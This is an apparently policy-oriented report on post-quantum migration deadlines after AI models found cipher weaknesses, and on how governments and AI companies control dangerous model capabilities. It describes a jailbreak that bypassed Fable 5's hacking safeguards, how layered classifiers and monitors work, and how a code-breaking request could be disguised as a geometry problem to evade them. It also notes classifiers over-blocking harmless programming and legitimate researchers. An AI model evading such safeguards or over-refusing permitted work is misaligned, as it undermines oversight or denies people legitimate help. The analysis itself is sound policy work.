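The US government had already shortened its timetable in June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14412, "Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks". The order puts key agreement before signatures. Ars Technica's *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* (2026) gives the exact dates for the most important systems, and agencies must finish everything by 2035, according to Matishak and Martin. *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), a memo from the White House budget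 office (OMB), tells agencies to rank their systems and plan the work. The memo excludes national security systems, which follow the NSA's own rules and have a deadline of 1 January 2027, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

| Who and what | Deadline |
|---|---|
| New equipment for US national security systems, with some exceptions | 1 January 2027 |
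| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems | First half of 2027, critical systems earlier |
| Google's own systems | 2029 |
| High-value and high-impact US systems, key agreement | 31 December 2030 |
| High-value and high-impact US systems, signatures | 31 December 2031 |
| All US agency systems | 2035 |
| Highest-priority British systems | End of 2030 |

Some of these dates look late under Mosca's inequality. If an important US system sends a file with the old encryption in December 2030, and the file must stay secret for 10 years, the government is relying on nobody having an attack before December 2040. For a less important system that migrates in 2035, that date is 2045.

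NIST's timetable was already out of date. In October, NIST published *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), a report on replacing the older algorithms. According to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026), the report deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve keys of every approved size after 2030. NIST uses "deprecated" to mean that people can still use an algorithm but have to accept some risk. Six weeks later, NIST said it was reassessing how long the older standards will remain adequate and would soon release a more aggressive timetable.

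Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their migrations to take several more years before they moved the date to the first half of 2027. Both companies are young, run mostly modern software and are obvious targets for foreign intelligence services, so they have good reasons to hurry whatever the findings are. The new date is therefore weak evidence about *z*, even though the companies know what they found. The NCSC, which also knows something about the discovery, did not change its 2030 deadline. Whitehouse said only that some people had treated the British dates as optional and that they "aren't optional".

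### Browsers and certificates

Much of the work on web traffic is already done. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption protects about 70 per cent of UK internet traffic, close to Cloudflare's figure for its browser traffic. Google turned on post-quantum key agreement by default in Chrome in 2024. A few companies make the main browsers and run the servers behind many large websites, so they could change both ends of a connection without users having to do anything. No small group of companies can update old hospital scanners or private factory networks in the same way.

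That 70 per cent refers to secrecy, not signatures. A website proves its identity with a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to it, and certificates are harder to convert because post-quantum signatures are bulky. An ordinary web connection typically involves five signatures and two public keys. With a 256-bit elliptic curve, each takes about 64 bytes, or 448 bytes altogether. With the smallest version of ML-DSA, a signature takes 2,420 bytes and a public key 1,312, so the total is

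5 × 2,420 + 2 × 1,312 = 14,724 bytes

or about 33 times as much, for every new connection. In 2025 Google and Cloudflare announced an experiment with a design that signs a large batch of certificates once. Each website then sends a short proof that its own certificate belongs to the batch.

In 2025, browser makers and the companies that issue certificates also voted to cut the maximum certificate lifetime from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. They had several reasons besides quantum computers, but the change will make it easier to switch algorithms, because a website that replaces its certificate every few weeks has to automate the job. The ability to switch quickly is called cryptographic agility, and NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) made it part of Britain's advice on 3 December. Upgrading key agreement before certificates was sensible when *z* looked long, but it will have left certificates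 vulnerable if the secret findings allow forgery within a few years.

### Slower research or slower publication

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the mathematical foundations of cryptography, accepts that researchers should take care over disclosing a discovery that threatens systems in use, particularly when defenders need time to respond. But she opposes slowing the research itself (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She argues that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a handful of AI laboratories, so slowing legitimate work doesn't stop an adversary from making the same discovery. It would also weaken the testing that gives people reason to trust a cipher.

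Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument the next day, and it soon became relevant to policy. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the NSA was considering sweeping restrictions on such research by AI companies. Both companies have an obvious interest in avoiding those restrictions. Goldwasser has an interest too, because she co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products. However, stricter limits on code-breaking research wouldn't clearly help or harm its sales.

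The companies' own account supports her on one point, since two laboratories separately found weaknesses in the same few months. This suggests that a third could too. Several researchers also independently discovered the secrets of fission and public-key cryptography.

Her argument is weaker on timing. Slower research could delay an adversary's discovery even if it didn't prevent it, for instance if the adversary copies American models or learns from American papers. By Mosca's inequality, a year's delay would protect up to a year's worth of data. But a pause would also delay the warning to defenders, and an adversary already close to the discovery would continue working. Whether a pause helps depends on how far behind the other laboratories are, which is hard to know from outside.

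### What others could do with the details

Two companies and one government hold most of the knowledge about these weaknesses, and they have shared some of it with Britain and at least one other company, Cloudflare. Everyone else has to defend the same kinds of systems without it. Soghoian understands that the experts who know more are sworn to secrecy and would risk losing access to the most important event in their field if they spoke up. Academic cryptographers have said little as a result. He worries that frightened organisations will rush their upgrades, at greater cost and with more disruption than a planned migration, and take down important systems.

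Knowing which algorithms are affected would help defenders choose what to replace first. Suppose a bank has 100 systems, 20 of which use an affected algorithm, and can replace 20 systems a year. If it knows which algorithm is affected, it can replace all 20 in the first year. If it doesn't, and picks systems for unrelated reasons, it will replace about four of them in the first year and can't be sure it has replaced them all until the end of the fifth. The bank will do the same amount of work either way, because quantum computers threaten all its older public-key systems, but with an attack a few years away, the order matters a great deal.

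The name would also help attackers. A rival laboratory already knows that some widely used cryptography has a mathematical weakness that a current AI model can find. It would still have to search several systems without knowing which approach works, and the name would save it most of that effort. But only a few public-key systems are in wide use, and a laboratory with enough computing power could have its models search all of them at once. If so, keeping the name secret harms defenders more than it hinders the most capable attackers.

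Engineers can replace an algorithm without knowing how the attack on it works, but an attacker needs the method, so there is a good case for keeping the method secret until most of the affected systems have changed. The companies could also publish roughly how much computing an attack would take, such as whether a large government computer would need a week or a century, and whether the attack requires a quantum computer. That would let other people estimate *z* themselves. Google released its figures this way in March, supported by a zero-knowledge proof, though Gidney later argued that such figures also help people trying to rediscover the method.

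### One government as the first to know

Reporting a flaw in a widely used encryption method to the US government means, in practice, telling the NSA, which breaks codes as well as making them. The flaw could be valuable to the agency until foreign users switch to new encryption, and it may also let the agency read encrypted messages it has already recorded.

Soghoian raises the possibility that the NSA had found the weaknesses earlier and kept them secret. Only people with access to classified information could know. Whitehouse called the discovery "new", which is weak evidence against this, because the NCSC belongs to GCHQ and works closely with the NSA. But he would probably have said the same thing either way. The NSA's advice that everyone replace the older systems as fast as they can is better evidence. An agency planning to rely on these weaknesses for years would be unlikely to give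 that advice, although it could still use them against people who are slow to act.

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to reveal security flaws it finds. Soghoian thinks the process favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. He wants people from outside the intelligence agencies to take part in such decisions, because secrecy harms the whole economy. The same reasoning applies to other countries, since a hospital in Brazil or a bank in Kenya may use the same algorithms as an American one. It isn't public which governments besides Britain's have received a briefing.

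Anthropic and OpenAI had few good alternatives. If they had told every government, the secret would probably have leaked, and some of those governments would have exploited the weaknesses. Telling only the makers of the affected software would have left out the officials who can order a move to new encryption. But coordinated disclosure usually comes with a deadline, and the companies' joint statement of 5 December gives no date or condition for naming the algorithms.

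## Proposed and existing controls on AI research capabilities, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government promptly about the December weaknesses, but their joint statement doesn't mention any rule that required them to. By then governments and AI companies had spent three years writing rules for powerful models. Most of those rules cover the model itself or its users, and barely address what a model discovers.

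### The 2023 order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that had at least tens of billions of parameters, worked in many contexts, and performed well at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, presumably because users might get around them.

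The order used computing power as a stand-in for a model's capabilities, which are hard to know before the model exists. A company had to report to the Commerce Department if it trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the data were mainly biological sequences. The order set no separate threshold for mathematics. The company had to describe the training, the protection of the finished model against theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do harm. It didn't need permission to proceed.

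Training compute is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. The program that listed 40,000 toxic molecules in 2022 ran on a seven-year-old Mac, and the order would not have covered it. But compute is one of the few things a company knows about a model before training starts. A company that crossed the threshold also only had to file paperwork, so a badly placed threshold would have done little harm.

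President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, on 20 January 2025. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports a few months earlier but had not finalized it.

### What the company frameworks cover

After the repeal, the most detailed American rules were the ones AI companies had written for themselves. In a typical safety framework, a company names some dangerous capabilities, explains how it tests for them, and promises stronger protection once a model has them. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compared company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that nine companies had defined capability thresholds.

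Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and one for AI systems that might sabotage the people relying on them. Another covers models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For this threshold, the company currently tests only for automated AI research, partly because it is easier to assess. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, nuclear weapons or cryptanalysis.

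Anthropic has a second framework, written to comply with California law, which it says covers cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage, and loss of control. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Under that framework, OpenAI also studies nuclear and radiological risks but sets no thresholds for them. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and for cyberattacks.

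| Framework | Where cryptanalysis would fall | Where quantum computing would fall | Where nuclear weapons physics would fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, main policy | Nowhere | Nowhere | "Weapons development", not yet tested |
| Anthropic, California framework | Cyber offence | Nowhere obvious | Nuclear threats |
| OpenAI | Cybersecurity | Nowhere obvious | Nuclear, without thresholds |
| Google DeepMind | Cyberattacks | Nowhere obvious | Weapons of mass destruction |

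Cryptanalysis fits badly under the "cyber" risk category, because the people who drew up that category were thinking mostly of software flaws. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample showing companies how they might comply with European and Californian rules, suggests several cyber thresholds. One is a model that solves half of the hacking challenges that would take a median expert eight hours. A model could reach that threshold by breaking into practice servers, with no knowledge of the mathematics of lattices, and one that fell short could still find a new attack on a cipher.

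Leaving quantum computing out of these frameworks is more defensible, because a better error-correcting code harms nobody until someone builds a machine that can use it, and the same code would help chemists. But the omission means that none of the frameworks would clearly have applied to the AI-assisted search behind the 10,000-atom design for breaking elliptic-curve keys.

Critics of company frameworks usually object that a company can rewrite its own promises. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 it replaced this commitment with a list of measures it would take alone and a more ambitious list it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the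 least careful ones would set the pace. It still promises to delay in some circumstances, for example if it has a very capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

That is a serious argument about pausing, since a company that pauses could lose its market position, but it is a much weaker reason for leaving out rules on discoveries. A company does not fall behind its competitors by reporting a weakness it finds in a cipher, so it could promise to report such weaknesses without waiting for other companies to do the same.

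### Filters on questions and answers

Companies also control what a model will do for a particular user. The simplest method is to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Because users keep finding ways around refusals, companies add classifiers, such as the 2025 nuclear classifier. Under a plan that Anthropic (2026) first published in October 2024, classifiers check both the question and the answer while the model is still writing. Slower monitors then review finished conversations, with an inexpensive model passing anything suspicious to a stronger one. Staff retrain the classifiers on each new method found for getting past them.

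Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 routes certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and the copying of models to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Users still get an answer, but from a model that Anthropic considers unable to complete the most dangerous tasks.

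Attackers and defenders often ask for the same help, because both need to find flaws in software, whether to exploit or fix them. Anthropic therefore sorts cyber requests into four categories, from most clearly dangerous to most clearly harmless, and doesn't try to block everything that could conceivably help an attacker.

Harmful requests are harder to identify in cryptanalysis than in ordinary hacking. NIST invites people to attack the algorithms it is considering, so a request to break one is normal from an honest researcher. A request can also leave out any mention of cryptography. The central step in the attack on HAWK, a signature scheme, was to find a hidden symmetry of a lattice from the lengths of some vectors and the angles between them. Someone could ask a model to do this as a geometry problem, and a classifier would have to recognise the connection to HAWK. Blocking every question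 of that type would also block a good deal of pure mathematics.

One approach is to judge a response by how much it adds to what attackers can already do. IT Brief New Zealand reports that a draft framework from Anthropic applies this test to ways of bypassing safeguards, using the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in 2021. Finding the flaw before then would have helped attackers greatly, but finding it now would add nothing because ordinary scanning tools detect it. The test works well for known flaws. But nobody can judge the value of a new attack on a cipher until the model has found it, and the classifier has to decide before then, based only on the question.

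Developers can reduce false alarms. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how staff rewrote the biology rules in more detail, consulted a range of experts and retrained the classifier, which then blocked far fewer harmless requests than at launch. The same approach might help cryptographers. It would not have helped Fluri and colleagues when safeguards stopped them from scoring Fable 5 on their code-breaking benchmark, because their requests were real attempts to break ciphers.

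Anthropic acknowledges in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that perfect resistance to "jailbreaks", or ways of bypassing safeguards, is probably impossible at present. It aimed to make any bypass either narrow or very expensive to develop, and to catch the people who use one. For that purpose it keeps customers' Fable data for 30 days, which some customers dislike.

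### Access for vetted users

If a request doesn't reveal whether the person making it is a defender, the AI company can vet the person. Anthropic's 2024 plan allowed partners to work with some safeguards relaxed if they were trustworthy and their intended use was beneficial.

The largest trial of this idea was Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, to find flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a set of proposals from June 2026, says the model found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. The model's successor, Mythos 5, is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic offered it to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure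 providers in collaboration with the US government.

Vetting leaves out most of the people who need protection. A private company chooses who gets access, and it is unlikely to choose a hospital in Kenya or a cryptographer at a small university. Shared software partly makes up for this, because when a browser maker with early access to the model fixes a flaw, the hospital gets the fix in its next update.

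Shared repairs of this kind work less well for cryptography. A vetted expert who finds that an algorithm is weak can't repair it for others, because every organisation that uses it has to replace it in its own systems. Someone has to tell all of them, so the early warning no longer stays within a trusted group.

### Eighteen days of export control

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 came out, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence for any foreign person to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including Anthropic's foreign employees working in the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that a US official confirmed the order. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

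The government was worried that someone had bypassed the safeguards on Fable's hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had turned up only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. It said that if every company had to withdraw a model for a fault like this, there would be no new models. The company thinks governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with clear and fair procedures.

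The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the order's legal basis as new in two respects. The department had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology, as distinct from its parameters or source code. It also treated use over the internet as an export, although three of its published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, had led companies to believe that remote use of software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order struck down.

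The department relied partly on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that there were grounds for concern about those services, but could find no precedent for applying the rule to every foreign national. Nationality is also a crude test, since the order as written would have denied access to a Canadian engineer at Anthropic but allowed it for an American criminal.

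On 26 June the department exempted some "trusted partners" and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the restriction on Mythos 5. It ended the restrictions on both models on 30 June, in a letter that Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported bypass more than 99 per cent of the time. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that the classifier also made Fable flag harmless requests more often during routine programming.

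The best argument for the order is its speed, since no other US rule could have taken a model out of use within hours. The government could also reverse it once satisfied. But for two weeks the order left the people defending power grids and hospitals without Mythos 5. The episode also seems to have changed behaviour beyond Anthropic. On 26 June, another developer released its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request.

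### Laws about incidents

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. According to Anthropic's summary of the law, developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and send it confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

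The law's definition of an incident covers deaths or injuries after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single event causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The event must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes control. A model that finds a weakness in a cipher and tells its developers does not meet this definition. Even if criminals later used the method in a cyberattack, the model would not have carried out the attack.

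New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must then publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor may find that a company has ignored its own framework, but will have nothing to check on cryptanalysis if the framework omits it.

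The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it presumes to include any trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. These developers must assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how. It always requires an assessment of four risks, including cyber offence and weapons of mass destruction, and sets deadlines of two to fifteen days for reporting incidents, depending on the harm. METR's model framework, which follows the code, defines cyber offence to include anything that greatly increases the damage attackers can do, which is broad enough to cover codebreaking. Under the framework, the developer starts assessing risk when training starts and updates its report to the authorities when the risk changes materially. A developer might therefore have to tell EU officials that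 its model has become good at breaking codes, though it would not have to say which code.

None of these laws appears to require a developer to report a dangerous discovery as such. The argument for adding that duty is that reporting a weakness could prevent damage, whereas an incident report comes afterward. But legislators would have trouble defining a dangerous discovery. AI models have broken dozens of deliberately weakened algorithms in tests, and almost none of those results mattered to anyone's security. A law that covered all of them would bring officials more reports than they could handle. If it covered only "serious" weaknesses, companies would decide what was serious, and some might prefer not to look for weaknesses at all.

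A reporting duty would also create a list of unrepaired weaknesses that would be tempting to steal or exploit. Since 2021, China has required makers of network products to tell its government about flaws in them within 48 hours, and security researchers elsewhere worry that its intelligence services benefit. People in other countries could have the same worry about a duty to report to Washington. The "born secret" rule would presumably cover nuclear weapons design data that an AI model had worked out, but there is no such rule for codes.

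Anthropic has proposed a federal law that would let the government block dangerous AI releases. It would apply to companies that train models with over 10²⁵ operations and have more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. Companies that broke it would face fines tied to their worldwide revenue, rising with repeated violations. The proposal covers biology, cyber risk, loss of control and automated AI research. On cyber risk, it discusses software vulnerabilities but not weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption, although Anthropic told HAWK's designers about such a weakness in the same month it published the proposal.

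### The six-month lag

Every control on access depends on users having to go through the company, which they don't have to do with open-weight models. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* points out that a model's parameters can't be recalled once they are published, and that users can cheaply retrain the model to remove its safeguards. An open-weight model can run on a private machine with no classifier, no vetting and no record of the questions.

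Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed models at cyber tasks by six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). If the gap stays the same, a downloadable model as good at hacking as Mythos 5, released in June 2026, will be available by about the end of 2026. Access controls therefore delay misuse of any particular ability by roughly half a year but can't prevent it.

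Whether six months is enough depends on what defenders need to do. Software makers usually need at most a few months to prepare a fix, so Glasswing's partners can gain a real advantage. Anthropic and OpenAI might just be able to replace their own cryptography in that time, but Google and the US government expect to need years. For organisations like these, a six-month control covers only a small part of the migration, although it still protects whatever they send during those months.

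The estimate is for cyber tasks in general, and codebreaking may differ. On the benchmark by Fluri and colleagues, the open-weight GLM-5.2 broke 32 of the 49 algorithms with known attacks, two more than Claude Opus 4.6, which dates from February 2026. That fits a lag of about half a year or less. On the other 142 algorithms, where memory helps less, GLM-5.2 broke 24 and Mythos 5 broke 61, so GLM-5.2 may be further behind at finding new attacks. Defenders also have more time when an unreleased model finds a weakness, as with the December weaknesses, because public models have to catch up first.

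The Centre for Future Generations proposes a tiered system in which developers publish a model's parameters only after showing that release would be safe enough. It notes that one company can now freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Getting every capable developer to take part would be difficult. Alibaba and DeepSeek in China favour open release, and if even one capable developer stays out, its models will still be available where the system applies. Shared testing standards might still persuade some developers to hold back, particularly if their own governments come to see the models as a threat to themselves.

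The European rules already account for the lag between closed and open models. As METR describes them, a developer must guard a model's parameters against theft only until anyone can download a more capable model. After that, there would be little to gain from stealing the parameters.

### HAWK and the December weaknesses under each rule

Nobody depended on HAWK, whereas the December weaknesses are in cryptography that protects the internet, but the rules treat the two findings almost alike.

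| Rule | HAWK attack | December weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 order, if still in force | Possibly a mention in test results | Probably a report of test results to the Commerce Department |
| Anthropic's main policy | Nothing | Nothing specific |
| OpenAI's framework | Does not apply | Stronger protection for the model, if it crossed the cyber threshold |
| Classifiers and vetting of customers | Nothing, since staff did the work | Nothing, for the same reason |
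| June 2026 export order | Nothing about the finding | Nothing, since it had ended |
| California's SB 53 | No incident to report | No known incident; perhaps a line in a confidential summary |
| New York and Illinois laws | Not yet in force | Not yet in force |
| EU AI Act and code | No incident to report | Perhaps an assessment of the model; no known incident |

The repealed order came closest to requiring companies to report the December weaknesses. It required them to share the results of red-team tests, and Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses while testing the capabilities of unreleased models. But the order would have applied only if the models had been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and if testing a model's skill at cryptography counted as red-teaming. Even then, a company could have reported a high score without identifying the cipher the model had broken.

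Since December the two companies have been strengthening the safeguards on their internal and commercial models to stop the models from helping to develop new attacks on "widely used cryptography". These safeguards would still allow another attack like the one on HAWK, which was only a candidate standard. It is less clear how they would apply to AES, which is very widely used. A filter that blocked attacks on cut-down versions of AES would also block the warnings that such attacks provide.

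The US export list is older than any of these controls and may matter more. It has long covered products designed to defeat encryption and the know-how for making them, but it exempts research that the researchers are free to publish and intend to publish. Anthropic planned to publish the HAWK attack, so it could probably send the details without a licence to the scheme's designers, some of whom work in Europe. The companies are keeping the December methods secret, in consultation with the government, so the exemption probably doesn't cover them. If it doesn't, explaining the methods to a foreign colleague, even one in the same office, could require a licence.
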